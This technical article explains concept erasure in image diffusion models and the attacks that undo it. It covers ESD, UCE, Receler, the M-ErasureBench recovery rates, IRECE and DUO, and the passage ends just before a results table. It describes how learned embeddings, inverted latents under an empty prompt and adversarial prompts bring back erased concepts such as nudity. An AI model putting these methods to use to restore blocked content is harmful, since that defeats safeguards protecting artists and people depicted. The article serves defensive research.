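# Erasing concepts from image generators so that image inputs and latents cannot bring them back

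## What does concept erasure change, and which inputs does it leave open?

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept while keeping its other abilities. The concept may be an artist's style, a real person's face, a class of objects, or a kind of unsafe content such as nudity. Erasure is needed because text-to-image models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures scraped from the internet. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, list copyrighted styles, explicit content and private material among what these models can reproduce.

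Concept erasure edits the weights of a finished model, and the result is called an erased model. Other remedies have known drawbacks. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with public weights, spent 150,000 GPU-hours training version 2.0 from scratch on data without explicit images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts that tend to draw out inappropriate content. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from version 2.0. The first release of Stable Diffusion also included a filter that censors finished pictures, but anyone with the code can switch it off.

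Most erasure methods change how a generator links words to pictures. But generators also take other inputs, so a concept may still come back through an image even when prompting with its name no longer produces it.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An encoder compresses an image x into a latent z, a much smaller grid of numbers. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, an image 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. The model generates entirely in latents, and a decoder turns them back into images.

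Training starts from the latent of a real picture. The training code picks a timestep t, draws random Gaussian noise ε of the same shape, and mixes the two:

z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε

As t grows, the signal coefficient α_t falls and the noise coefficient σ_t rises, until almost nothing of the picture remains. In the usual schedule, α_t² + σ_t² = 1. A network called the denoiser takes the noisy latent z_t, the timestep t and an embedding c of the caption (a list of vectors that a text encoder computes from the words). It predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared difference between this prediction and the true noise ε.

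The denoiser's noise prediction also determines a predicted picture, because the mixing formula can be solved for the clean latent. If the denoiser outputs ε̂, the implied clean latent is (z_t − σ_t ε̂)/α_t. For example, if the latent is a single number, z = 1, with α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and noise ε = 0.5, the noisy latent is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. An output of 0.5 then implies the correct clean latent, (1.1 − 0.3)/0.8 = 1, while an output of 1.5 implies 0.25, a different picture. Fine-tuning the denoiser to erase a concept means changing these outputs.

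To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, called the initial noise. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise, and the sampler computes the clean latent this implies and moves to a slightly less noisy latent. After repeating this, often for 50 steps, the decoder produces the image. Some samplers add fresh noise during these steps. Others, such as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), are deterministic, so the prompt and the initial noise together determine the image. The initial noise is therefore also an input, although most people who type prompts never set it.

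### Guidance and the empty prompt

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed what became the standard way to strengthen a prompt's influence. During training they replace the condition with an empty one, ∅, at random with some fixed probability. A single network thereby learns to predict noise both with a caption and without any. The output under the empty prompt is the unconditional prediction. At sampling time the two combine:

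ε_guided = ε(z_t, ∅) + s [ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

The bracket is the direction in which the prompt shifts the prediction, or the concept direction when the prompt names a concept. The guidance scale is s (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with s = 1 + w). *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022), a tutorial, explains that at s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the model uses only the conditional prediction, and above 1 it also moves away from the unconditional prediction.

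Experiments on erasure commonly set the guidance scale s to 7.5, which makes the guided prediction 7.5 times the conditional prediction minus 6.5 times the unconditional one. If the unconditional prediction is 0.2 and the prediction for "Van Gogh" is 0.8, the guided prediction is 7.5 × 0.8 − 6.5 × 0.2 = 4.7. Because the formula includes the unconditional prediction, the denoiser runs under the empty prompt at every guided step, whatever the user typed, and any change to that prediction affects every guided picture.

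### Two kinds of attention

Text enters the denoiser at particular places. In Stable Diffusion the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input in stages and then expands it again, and cross-attention layers sit at many of those stages. In the formulation of Rombach and colleagues, such a layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the queries Q come from the image features and the keys K and values V come from the text embedding (d is the length of each key vector). Each position in the image scores itself against every word piece in the prompt and receives a mixture of their values, weighted by the scores. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on attention in these models, shows that the scores for "cat" and "bird" concentrate where the cat and the bird appear in the picture.

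Self-attention has the same form, but its queries, keys and values all come from the image features. Positions in these features, such as those covering two parts of a car, exchange information without any text input.

Gandikota and colleagues illustrate the difference between cross-attention and self-attention with two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention's contribution depended on that word, while self-attention contributed to the car's features in both pictures. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, since it consists of one pair of heatmaps from a single block of the network. But it suggests that some of what the model has learned about how cars look is stored in layers that no prompt reaches directly.

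### The standard objective

Text-keyed erasure ties its training signal to prompts or text embeddings that name the concept. Kim and Qi give a general template for fine-tuning, which trains the new model's prediction for the unwanted prompt (such as "Van Gogh") to match the original model's prediction for an acceptable prompt (such as "artist"). A faster family of methods skips gradient descent and solves for new cross-attention matrices that map the unwanted embedding to the old matrices' output for the acceptable one. Both approaches need an embedding of the concept's name.

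The best-known fine-tuning method is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, by Gandikota and colleagues. They begin with the distribution they would like the edited model to have. It should produce an image x with its original probability, divided by a power η of the probability that the original model's own implicit classifier assigns the concept label c to x:

P_erased(x) ∝ P_orig(x) / P_orig(c | x)^η

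Bayes' rule rewrites the classifier in terms of the model's conditional and unconditional distributions. Taking gradients of the logarithm then turns each distribution into a noise prediction, which gives the training target:

ε_erased(z_t, c) ← ε_orig(z_t, ∅) − η [ε_orig(z_t, c) − ε_orig(z_t, ∅)]

ESD's training target is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, so the trained model's output already has a multiple of the concept direction subtracted instead of added.

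Training needs no images, because the model being edited generates partly denoised latents with the concept's name as the prompt. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in each latent twice, once with that prompt and once with an empty one. The procedure combines the two predictions into a target and updates the edited model one step towards it. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with one example each.

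In the earlier example, the original model's unconditional prediction is 0.2 and its prediction for "Van Gogh" is 0.8, so the concept direction is 0.6. The target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 at η = 1 and −1.6 at η = 3. If training reaches the η = 1 target exactly and leaves the unconditional prediction unchanged, prompting with "Van Gogh" steers the image away from the artist, because a guided step with s = 7.5 now yields 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −4.3 instead of the original 4.7.

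Erasure works fairly well on prompts. ESD at η = 1 cut the number of flagged images by 83%, from 796 to 134. Raising η to 3 and 10 brought the reduction to 88% and 92%, but increasingly damaged other content. Some concepts were harder to erase. A model trained to erase "church" tended to remove the crosses and keep the building, and a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of its images, down from 74% before erasure.

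Newer flow-matching models predict a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move, instead of the noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an ESD loss adapted to velocities, with the same negative guidance.

### Predictions that the loss never constrains

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the ESD target out as an explicit loss, which makes its reach easy to check:

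L = E ‖ ε_erased(z_t, c) − ( ε_orig(z_t, ∅) − η [ε_orig(z_t, c) − ε_orig(z_t, ∅)] ) ‖²

Training can change only the weights in ε_erased(z_t, c). The empty prompt appears twice in the loss, both times as an input to the frozen original model, so the loss can be zero even if the edited model still outputs 0.2 under the empty prompt, as before. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by also training on the unconditional prediction.

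The loss also does not constrain any embedding other than c. These embeddings include those of unrelated prompts, so Zhang and colleagues added a retention loss, which keeps the edited model close to the original on content that should survive. They also include vectors outside the vocabulary that still evoke the concept.

Then there are the latents. ESD trains on those that sampling reaches from random noise under the concept's name. A latent that someone computes from a photograph need not resemble any of them, and the target itself gets weaker on latents that already show the concept. Suppose a half-denoised latent is already recognisably a Van Gogh. The original model will continue it as a Van Gogh with or without the name, so its two predictions nearly agree, at 0.75 and 0.80 say. The concept direction is then only 0.05, and the ESD target is 0.70. Even perfect training would barely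 alter what the model does from there. (The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds wherever the two predictions are close.)

Predictions that the loss leaves unconstrained can still change, because all of them come from the same weights and an edit made for one prompt can affect others. How much they change depends on which weights the method trains, and Gandikota and colleagues offer two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and it removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him while hardly affecting other artists' styles. ESD-u trains the remaining layers, and it also removed Van Gogh's traits from pictures in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it. So in 2023 they already knew that the choice of layers matters for text-independent erasure. However, both versions use the same loss, and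 any protection it gives under the empty prompt is a side effect whose size has to be measured.

### Inputs other than words

A learned embedding is a text-embedding vector optimised to make the generator reproduce what a few example images show. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced the technique, Textual Inversion, which people use to personalise a generator, for example to get pictures of their own dog. The vector enters through cross-attention, as a word's embedding does, but it is learned from images and need not lie near the embedding of the concept's name.

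An inverted latent is a starting latent computed from an existing image so that sampling reproduces that image. Editing tools use inversion to change one thing in a photograph and keep the rest. The latent carries the content, so the prompt can be empty. A text-free inversion probe, such as TINA+, tests whether inverted latents can bring back the erased concept under the empty prompt.

An image-prompt adapter lets a picture serve as the prompt instead of text. *IP-Adapter* (2023) adds a second cross-attention layer beside each existing one to handle only image features, using about 22 million extra parameters in total. These layers are separate from the text layers, so an edit confined to the text layers does not change how the adapter feeds image features into the generator.

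Image-to-image generation starts from a partly noised copy of a picture instead of pure noise, and inpainting regenerates a masked region while keeping the surroundings fixed. Both give the denoiser latents that already determine part of the image's content. Both are ordinary editing features, and Xiang and colleagues use them to prepare training images with the concept removed.

The last route needs no deliberate input. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) sketches a proof that an erased model has a nonzero probability of producing the concept by chance, assuming that some information about the concept survives in parts of the model's behaviour and that the sampler adds random noise as it runs. The result is limited because the probability could be as low as one in a billion images, and the first assumption grants most of what one would want to find out. Still, it shows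 why a set of test images without the concept cannot by itself establish that the concept is gone.

### Who can use which input

A user of a hosted service can use only the inputs the operator exposes, which are a text box and perhaps an image upload or an editing brush. The operator chooses the sampler and can filter both prompts and results. Someone who has the model's weights can set the initial latent, replace the text embedding with any vector, leave the prompt empty, attach an adapter, switch off filters and compute gradients through the whole network. They can also fine-tune the model, and a handful of images can be enough to bring an erased concept back.

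Gandikota and colleagues claimed in 2023 that their edit "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". This is true of the method of circumvention they had in mind, deleting a filter. But a user with the weights can also use every input described above, so the claim does not hold for that user, and later evidence has gone against it.

Research papers usually describe access as white-box or black-box. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for erasure across different kinds of input, computes the embedding or inverted latent on the erased model itself in its white-box tests. In its black-box tests, it computes the embedding or latent on an unedited model of the same architecture and transfers it to the erased model. This still requires a way to feed a raw vector or latent into the erased model, which a service with only a text box does not offer.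 The black-box results therefore apply more to someone with partial control of the pipeline than to an ordinary customer.

Weng and colleagues describe full access to the model as rare in practice, as do Kim and Qi. That seems right for a company that keeps its weights private. It is an odd assumption for openly released models such as Stable Diffusion, where the white-box case matters most because anyone can download the weights. One stated aim of ESD was to make weights safe to distribute.

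### Reading the numbers

The attack success rate is the share of recovery attempts after which a judge finds the concept in the output. Lower is better for the defender. Weng and colleagues report a close relative, the concept reproduction rate, which is the percentage of generated images in which an object detector finds the erased concept. (Kim and Qi's survey has an "erasure success rate" that, confusingly, also falls as erasure improves.)

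All of these results depend on how the erased concept is detected in the images. Xiang and colleagues use a classifier that sorts paintings into 129 styles, and they count an image as a Van Gogh only when that is the classifier's top answer. Even when the unedited model is given an ordinary Van Gogh prompt, only 76% of its images pass this test, so a recovery rate of 60% is much closer to full recovery than it looks. Nudity detectors can instead count too many images. The same group found that NudeNet, the detector most papers use, often flags censored or harmless pictures, and they replaced it with a vision-language model. Attack success rates from different papers may therefore differ as much because of the detection method as because of the defence.

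Two further measures track what the erased model can still do. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better. An image classifier turns each image into a vector of features, and FID compares the mean and spread of the two sets of vectors. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, embeds the image and the prompt, and the score is the similarity of the two embeddings, with higher scores being better. Papers usually compute both measures on about 30,000 everyday captions from COCO, a standard set of photographs.

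FID and CLIP scores are hard to compare across papers. For the same unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gandikota and colleagues report an FID of 14.5, Xiang and colleagues 14.0 and Zhang and colleagues 16.7. The first of these papers gives that model a CLIP score of 0.159 and the second gives 26.6. The second paper multiplies its scores by 100, but on that scale the first paper's score would still be only 15.9. The more useful comparison is between an erased model and its own baseline in the same table, though even that can mislead. ESD-u, trained to forget nudity, had a better FID than the original model, 13.7 against 14.5. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this may be because COCO contains no nudity, so a model that avoids it produces images closer to the reference photographs. Scores on everyday captions also reveal little about damage to related concepts. A model that lost half of the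 Impressionists along with Van Gogh could still score well on photographs of buses and kitchens.

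## How often do concepts return when the input is an embedding or a latent?

In M-ErasureBench, presented at the computer vision conference WACV in March 2026, Weng and colleagues measured how often embeddings and latents bring back erased concepts. With full access to an erased model, an inverted latent as the starting point and an empty prompt, they recovered the erased object more than nine times in ten. They also proposed a repair, IRECE, which acts during sampling and doesn't change the model's weights.

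### How the benchmark works

M-ErasureBench covers text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. Weng and colleagues test embeddings and latents with both white-box and black-box access, which makes five scenarios including text prompts. The embeddings and latents come from the erased model itself in the white-box scenarios and from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the black-box ones. On their conference poster, Weng and colleagues call the black-box setting "gray-box", which is more accurate.

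The concepts are the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image classification dataset: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Three methods erase them from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

- ESD, the negative-guidance method described above.
- UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which solves directly for new cross-attention matrices.
- Receler, which trains small add-on modules and uses adversarial prompts during training.

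For ordinary prompts, Weng and colleagues generate 150 images per class, using five templates, such as "A photo of" followed by the class name, with 30 random seeds each. The unedited model's images for these prompts serve as reference images for the other tests. Textual Inversion learns an embedding from each reference image over 1,500 optimisation steps, and the learned vector goes into the same templates.

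To get an inverted latent, they run the deterministic DDIM sampler backwards, from the reference image to noise. At each timestep the denoiser predicts the noise ε̂, which implies a clean latent, and the next latent is a noisier mixture of the two:

z_{t+1} = α_{t+1} (z_t − σ_t ε̂)/α_t + σ_{t+1} ε̂

Ordinary sampling uses the same formula with t − 1 in place of t + 1. The erased model then samples from the resulting latent in 50 steps at a guidance scale of 7.5.

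The concept reproduction rate here depends on GroundingDINO, a detector that searches a picture for an object named in text. The unedited model scores 96.1% on ordinary prompts, so that is roughly the ceiling. Weng and colleagues don't report how often the detector finds an object that isn't there. All the reference images come from Stable Diffusion, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the attacks work with real photographs.

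### Recovery rates by input

The table gives average concept reproduction rates over the ten classes, in per cent. The rows for inverted latents use the empty prompt.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
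| Learned embedding, black-box, noisy references | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Inverted latent, white-box | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Inverted latent, black-box | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

Receler failed least against embeddings. Because of its adversarial training, adversarial prompts and embeddings learned on the unedited model brought the object back only about as often as ordinary prompts did. But embeddings learned on the erased model brought it back in 56% of images on average. The rate was 18% for birds and 23% for horses, but 90% for trucks and 92% for dogs.

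The row for noisy references comes from a stronger version of the black-box attack. Weng and colleagues add random noise of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel to each reference image before learning the embedding, which raises ESD's rate from 41.2% to 74.0%. They argue that the noise shifts the embedding's meaning, making it harder to suppress. This fits how text-keyed erasure works, since an embedding learned on the unedited model probably lies close to the concept's ordinary name, where the edit is strongest, and noise moves it away.

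Adversarial training didn't help Receler against white-box inverted latents. Weng and colleagues say in their list of contributions that concepts return at rates above 90% under the empty prompt "when adversarial training is absent", but they report 94.4% in that setting for Receler, which is adversarially trained. Their qualification holds only for learned embeddings. With inverted latents, the three methods are within two points of each other and all close to the ceiling.

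The erasure methods differ more under black-box access, where ESD had the lowest failure rate, 57.3%. ESD's training must have changed the unconditional prediction enough to disrupt many of the latents, although its loss doesn't target this. UCE gave no such protection, because latents from the unedited model worked as well on it as latents computed on the erased model.

An attacker may not need the exact base model. Weng and colleagues also computed latents on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fed them to models erased from version 1.4. The concepts returned at rates of 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. Compared with latents from version 1.4, the rates were higher for ESD and Receler but lower for UCE, which fell from 95.2%, although the paper describes them as consistently higher. Weng and colleagues suggest that latents from a mismatched model fall outside the region where erasure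 training suppressed the concept, but the UCE result is evidence against this as a general explanation.

### Why the empty prompt is the hardest case

Weng and colleagues tried four prompts with the inverted latents: the empty prompt, the word "image", the word "object" and the name of the erased class. Each cell gives the white-box rate followed by the black-box rate.

| Prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
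|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92.9 / 57.3 | 94.9 / 95.2 | 94.4 / 79.0 |
| "image" | 70.7 / 40.7 | 74.7 / 58.9 | 77.3 / 44.8 |
| "object" | 55.7 / 53.1 | 47.9 / 36.9 | 56.9 / 54.4 |
| Class name | 57.5 / 39.5 | 91.2 / 34.7 | 59.7 / 28.0 |

The guidance formula suggests why the empty prompt does best. With c = ∅, the difference ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅) is zero, so the guidance scale has no effect and the sampler follows only the unconditional prediction. In the white-box test, the inversion also used this prediction, so sampling roughly retraces the path back to the reference image. Any other prompt adds a difference, multiplied by 7.5, that pushes sampling off this path.

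*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* distinguishes two ways erasure could work, either by interfering with the guidance towards the concept or by making the concept less likely even without a prompt. Interfering with guidance gives no protection when there is no guidance, and UCE's black-box result looks like a pure case of this failure.

UCE's 91.2% recovery rate with the class name as the prompt is odd, because naming an erased concept should make it harder to recover. UCE's edit may make the name act much like an empty prompt, so that the latent would determine the picture. The black-box rate of 34.7% is compatible with this explanation, since the name keeps its full meaning in the unedited model that computes those latents. Weng and colleagues don't test this explanation.

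These rates measure how often an attacker can get the object into the output. They don't prove that the erased model retains the concept, because standard inversion under the empty prompt can yield recognisable images even from a randomly initialised network, as *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found.

### IRECE: replacing part of the latent with noise

IRECE stands for Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure. It interrupts sampling once, at a chosen timestep t*, finds the part of the latent that seems to hold the concept, and overwrites it:

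1. The erased model denoises the latent as usual until it reaches t*.
2. A denoiser receives the current latent together with the name of the erased concept, such as "airplane". Its cross-attention layers score how strongly each position responds to that name.
3. IRECE enlarges the score maps from all layers to a common size and adds them into one map A.
4. A threshold τ turns the map into a mask M, with M = 1 wherever A is at least τ and M = 0 elsewhere.
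5. Fresh Gaussian noise ξ replaces the masked part of the latent: z_t* ← (1 − M) ⊙ z_t* + M ⊙ ξ, where ⊙ multiplies position by position.
6. The erased model continues from the changed latent to the finished image.

Suppose three neighbouring positions have scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5. With τ = 0.4 the mask is (0, 1, 1), so the first position keeps its value and the other two get random values. The erased model then fills them in from their surroundings.

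Weng and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.4 and apply IRECE at timestep t* = 781 out of 1,000, about a fifth of the way through sampling. If IRECE acts too early, the picture has little structure yet and the noise disrupts its layout. If it acts too late, too few steps remain to blend in the new region. With a low threshold, IRECE also removes neighbouring objects, while with a high one it leaves traces of the concept.

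In the abstract, Weng and colleagues give the gain as "up to 40%" for white-box inverted latents. The detailed results show that this figure is in percentage points and is the smallest of the three gains, not the largest. With an empty prompt, ESD's rate fell from 92.9% to 35.1% (about 58 points), Receler's from 94.4% to 42.2% (about 52) and UCE's from 94.9% to 54.5% (about 40). One supplementary table lists UCE's starting rate as 90.7%, but the ten class rates in the same row average 94.9%. Under black-box access, the rates fell by 28 points for ESD, 41 for Receler and 40 for UCE.

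This is a substantial improvement, but the models still do worse than on ordinary prompts. UCE's 54.5% is about three times its 18.5% for text. Results vary by class. With IRECE, ESD reproduced trucks in only 9% of images, while UCE still reproduced automobiles in 82%. With black-box access and a prompt that named the class, IRECE improved every method by fewer than ten points. The reported results cover only inverted latents, so they don't show whether IRECE helps against learned embeddings.

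The evidence that IRECE preserves visual quality is weaker, because Weng and colleagues support this claim only with example pictures. In these, airplanes, birds, deer, ships and trucks mostly vanish, while automobiles, cats, dogs, frogs and horses are replaced by something else, and the rest of the picture stays close to the reference. They report no FID, CLIP score or similar measure for the repaired images, and they don't test pictures that never contained the concept. The algorithm doesn't check whether the concept is present, so it turns any region that scores above the threshold into noise, even if the region shows a bird and the concept being erased is "airplane".

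### Limits of a repair that acts only during sampling

IRECE still searches for the concept by name, but the operator supplies the name, so an attacker can't avoid the search by leaving the prompt empty. The search depends on how well the model links the name to the image, and it suits objects best. An artist's style covers the whole image, so a mask that caught all of it would replace the whole image with noise. The benchmark contains no styles, so this is untested.

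Weng and colleagues give two accounts of which model computes the attention maps. In the main text, the unedited model does. In the supplementary algorithm, the erased model does under white-box access, and the unedited model does under black-box access. If the erased model computes the maps, the search relies on cross-attention layers that erasure may have altered. If the unedited model computes them, the operator has to keep it running alongside the erased one, and anyone who receives the complete system also receives a model that can still produce the concept.

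IRECE as specified would also fail to act when image-to-image generation starts from a lightly noised picture. It intervenes at timestep 781, but sampling can start after that point, at timestep 600 for example. An operator could move the intervention to a later step, but this would cause the blending problems that Weng and colleagues describe.

A more basic problem is that anyone who holds the weights can leave IRECE out, which restores the plain erased model and its recovery rates of 93% to 95%. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) raises this objection to inference-time methods in general, and also objects that they slow generation. Three such methods, not including IRECE, added between 14% and 126% to generation time on SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator. IRECE should add less time than methods that act throughout sampling, because it needs attention maps at only one step.

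*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) measures what such methods leave in the model. It estimates a barrier that is higher the more an erasure method has removed the concept from the denoiser's own predictions. The barrier averaged 257.6 for five models fine-tuned with ESD and 4.2 for 13 models protected by SLD, which steers sampling away from unwanted content. SLD works differently from IRECE, but both leave the denoiser's weights unchanged.

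A hosted service that controls its own sampler could still use IRECE as an extra layer of protection, since its customers can't switch it off. For openly released models, the protection has to be in the weights. *VisualErase*, by Xiang and colleagues, takes this approach by training the denoiser to turn latents that show the concept into pictures without it.

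## How can a model be trained to forget from images instead of prompts?

Training a model to forget a concept from images grew out of machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples (the forget set) from a finished model. Selective Amnesia (2023) trains a generator to produce something else in place of the forgotten concept and penalises changes to weights that matter for other concepts. SalUn (2024) uses gradients on the forget set to pick which weights to change and leaves the others fixed. EraseDiff (2024) trains the denoiser to predict the wrong noise on the forget set and the right noise on the remaining data.

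A method that uses a forget set can still depend on text, because a text-to-image model's training pictures come with captions. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) count Selective Amnesia among the methods that rely on prompts during training. Their method, DUO, uses pictures to define what the model should forget. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) did the same in *SafeGen*.

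### What a concept image adds to training

Image-based erasure trains on pictures of the concept, each turned into a noisy latent as in ordinary training. The original denoiser's prediction from that latent leads back to the picture, so erasure changes the prediction to lead somewhere else. With enough concept images and noise levels, training covers latents like those that sampling passes through when it generates the concept, whether from a prompt, a learned embedding or an inverted latent.

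ESD's training signal fades when a latent already shows the concept, as in the earlier Van Gogh example. An image-based loss still gives a signal on such latents, so it can change the model's prediction there.

The denoiser always takes a text embedding as input, but the text need not name the concept being erased. Li and colleagues use the empty prompt throughout training. Park and colleagues write their loss without a prompt and do not update the cross-attention layers, to make the edit depend less on text.

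Erasure based on images is harder to get around than erasure based on a concept's name, but an image identifies the concept less precisely because it also shows other things. Suppose the concept image is a nude woman in a forest. The simplest approach would be to increase the denoiser's error on noisy versions of this picture, but that would also damage the model's ability to draw women and forests.

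### How DUO uses pairs of images

DUO (Direct Unlearning Optimization) resolves the ambiguity by pairing each unsafe picture with a safe one that is otherwise as similar as possible. For nudity, Park and colleagues generate a picture with the prompt "naked", then make the safe version with SDEdit, a form of image-to-image generation. They add noise until the picture is three quarters of the way to pure noise, then denoise it while steering towards "dressed" and away from "naked". A nudity detector checks both pictures, and the code regenerates any that came out wrong.

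Changing only the prompt from "naked" to "dressed" works less well because the woman and the forest often change too. With SDEdit, the partly noised picture still determines the coarse layout. The heavy noise destroys fine detail, so the images don't match exactly, but the concept is the main consistent difference within the pairs.

Pairs are easy to make. The experiments used 256 for nudity, though in a separate test, using more than 64 brought little improvement. Violence was harder, so Park and colleagues split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, with 64 pairs each. They trained a separate LoRA (a small set of extra weights added to the existing layers) for each category, then merged the four.

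### The preference loss

DUO treats each pair as a preference for the safe picture x⁺ over the unsafe picture x⁻. It adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. The starting point is a reward r(x) that is higher for better pictures, with the probability of preferring x⁺ given by

P(x⁺ preferred to x⁻) = sigmoid(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻))

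The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. Training should raise the average reward without moving the new model's distribution p_new too far from the original p_orig. The objective therefore subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This problem has an exact solution:

p_new(x) = p_orig(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

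where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x) = β log(p_new(x)/p_orig(x)) + β log Z. In the difference r(x⁺) − r(x⁻), the terms with Z cancel. The preference probability then depends only on how much more or less likely each picture has become, so no separate reward model is needed.

A diffusion model can't easily compute the probability of a finished picture, because many denoising paths lead to it. DUO uses an approximation from earlier work, Diffusion-DPO, which replaces these probabilities with denoising errors. Let z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ be noisy latents of the safe and unsafe pictures, and let ε be the noise in them. Then

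D⁺ = ‖ε − ε_new(z_t⁺)‖² − ‖ε − ε_orig(z_t⁺)‖²

D⁻ = ‖ε − ε_new(z_t⁻)‖² − ‖ε − ε_orig(z_t⁻)‖²

L = −log sigmoid(β (D⁻ − D⁺))

Here ε_new and ε_orig are the predictions of the edited and original denoisers. D⁺ measures how much worse the edited model is than the original at denoising the safe picture, and D⁻ measures the same for the unsafe one. The loss falls when D⁻ rises or D⁺ falls, and training averages it over pairs, timesteps and noise.

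For a small example, let each latent be a single number, with ε = 0.5 and β = 10. The original model predicts 0.6 on the safe latent and 0.4 on the unsafe one, so both squared errors are 0.01. The edited model starts as a copy, which makes D⁺ and D⁻ zero, the preference probability 0.5 and the loss 0.693. The gradient of the loss with respect to each prediction is 1, so a step of size 0.05 lowers both predictions by 0.05:

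| | Before | After | Squared error after | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe latent | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | D⁺ = −0.0075 |
| Unsafe latent | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.0225 | D⁻ = +0.0125 |

The safe prediction has moved towards the true noise and the unsafe one away from it. The sigmoid's input is now 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, the preference probability is 0.55 and the loss is 0.598. (A real step changes shared weights rather than the predictions themselves, so the two can't move independently.)

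The example also shows why pairing helps. Where both pictures contain the same patch of forest and the same noise, the two predictions start out equal, so their loss gradients are equal and opposite and cancel. The remaining gradient comes from the areas where the pictures differ.

β controls how far this goes. The preference probability reaches 0.9 when β(D⁻ − D⁺) is about 2.2, which takes an error gap of 0.22 at β = 10 but only 0.022 at β = 100. Beyond that point the push fades. A small β therefore allows a larger change to the model, and when β is close to zero the push hardly fades at all. Park and colleagues found that images degrade in that case and unrelated content changes.

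### Keeping the output on pure noise

The limit set by β was not enough to preserve other abilities, so DUO adds a retention loss:

L_prior = ‖ε_orig(z_T) − ε_new(z_T)‖²

Here z_T is pure noise and λ is the weight on this term. The published final formula subtracts the term instead of adding it, evidently by mistake. Park and colleagues apply the term only at the last timestep, T, because keeping the old predictions at lower noise levels could preserve the visual features that training is supposed to remove. Without the term, pictures generated from everyday captions became unrecognisable when β was small.

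This choice matters for inverted latents because sampling from one begins at or near timestep T, where DUO keeps the edited model close to the original. Any protection has to come from later steps, where the latent contains more of the image and the preference loss has changed the predictions. Those later changes could be enough to block the concept, but prompt attacks don't test this directly because they start from random noise.

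### How well DUO resisted attacks

Park and colleagues tested nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 95 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, which searches for text whose embedding resembles that of an unsafe prompt, and 200 from SneakyPrompt, which disguises blocked words. They also used Concept Inversion, a white-box attack that uses the edited model to learn an embedding from unsafe images, then places it before the prompt. DUO's defence success rate, the share of outputs in which the judge doesn't find nudity, was nearly 90% against all three attacks. In another white-box test, which optimises prompts, DUO also had a better trade-off between defence and preservation than ESD, UCE and SPM (which trains small adapters).

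After erasing nudity at β = 250, DUO had an FID of 13.59 and a CLIP score of 30.84 on everyday captions, against 13.52 and 30.95 for the original model. When it erased violence, the FID was 13.37 at β = 1,000 but rose to 18.28 at β = 500, and the defences were less complete than for nudity. Park and colleagues suggest that violence is harder to unlearn because it is a more abstract concept.

Ring-A-Bell prompts produced intact safe pictures, but Concept Inversion, which uses learned embeddings, produced completely corrupted ones. Park and colleagues found it hard to block these embeddings unless the output no longer resembled a normal image. This is consistent with the loss, which pushes predictions on unsafe latents away from the correct noise without specifying what picture should appear instead. Corrupted images still count as successful defences, so the high score against Concept Inversion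 doesn't mean that the model has learned to draw a dressed person instead.

In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) retrained DUO with the official code at four values of β. The table gives defence success rates in per cent and, in brackets, similarity to the original model's images, where 1 means identical. The nudity test used the same 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, and the violence test used 150 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images.

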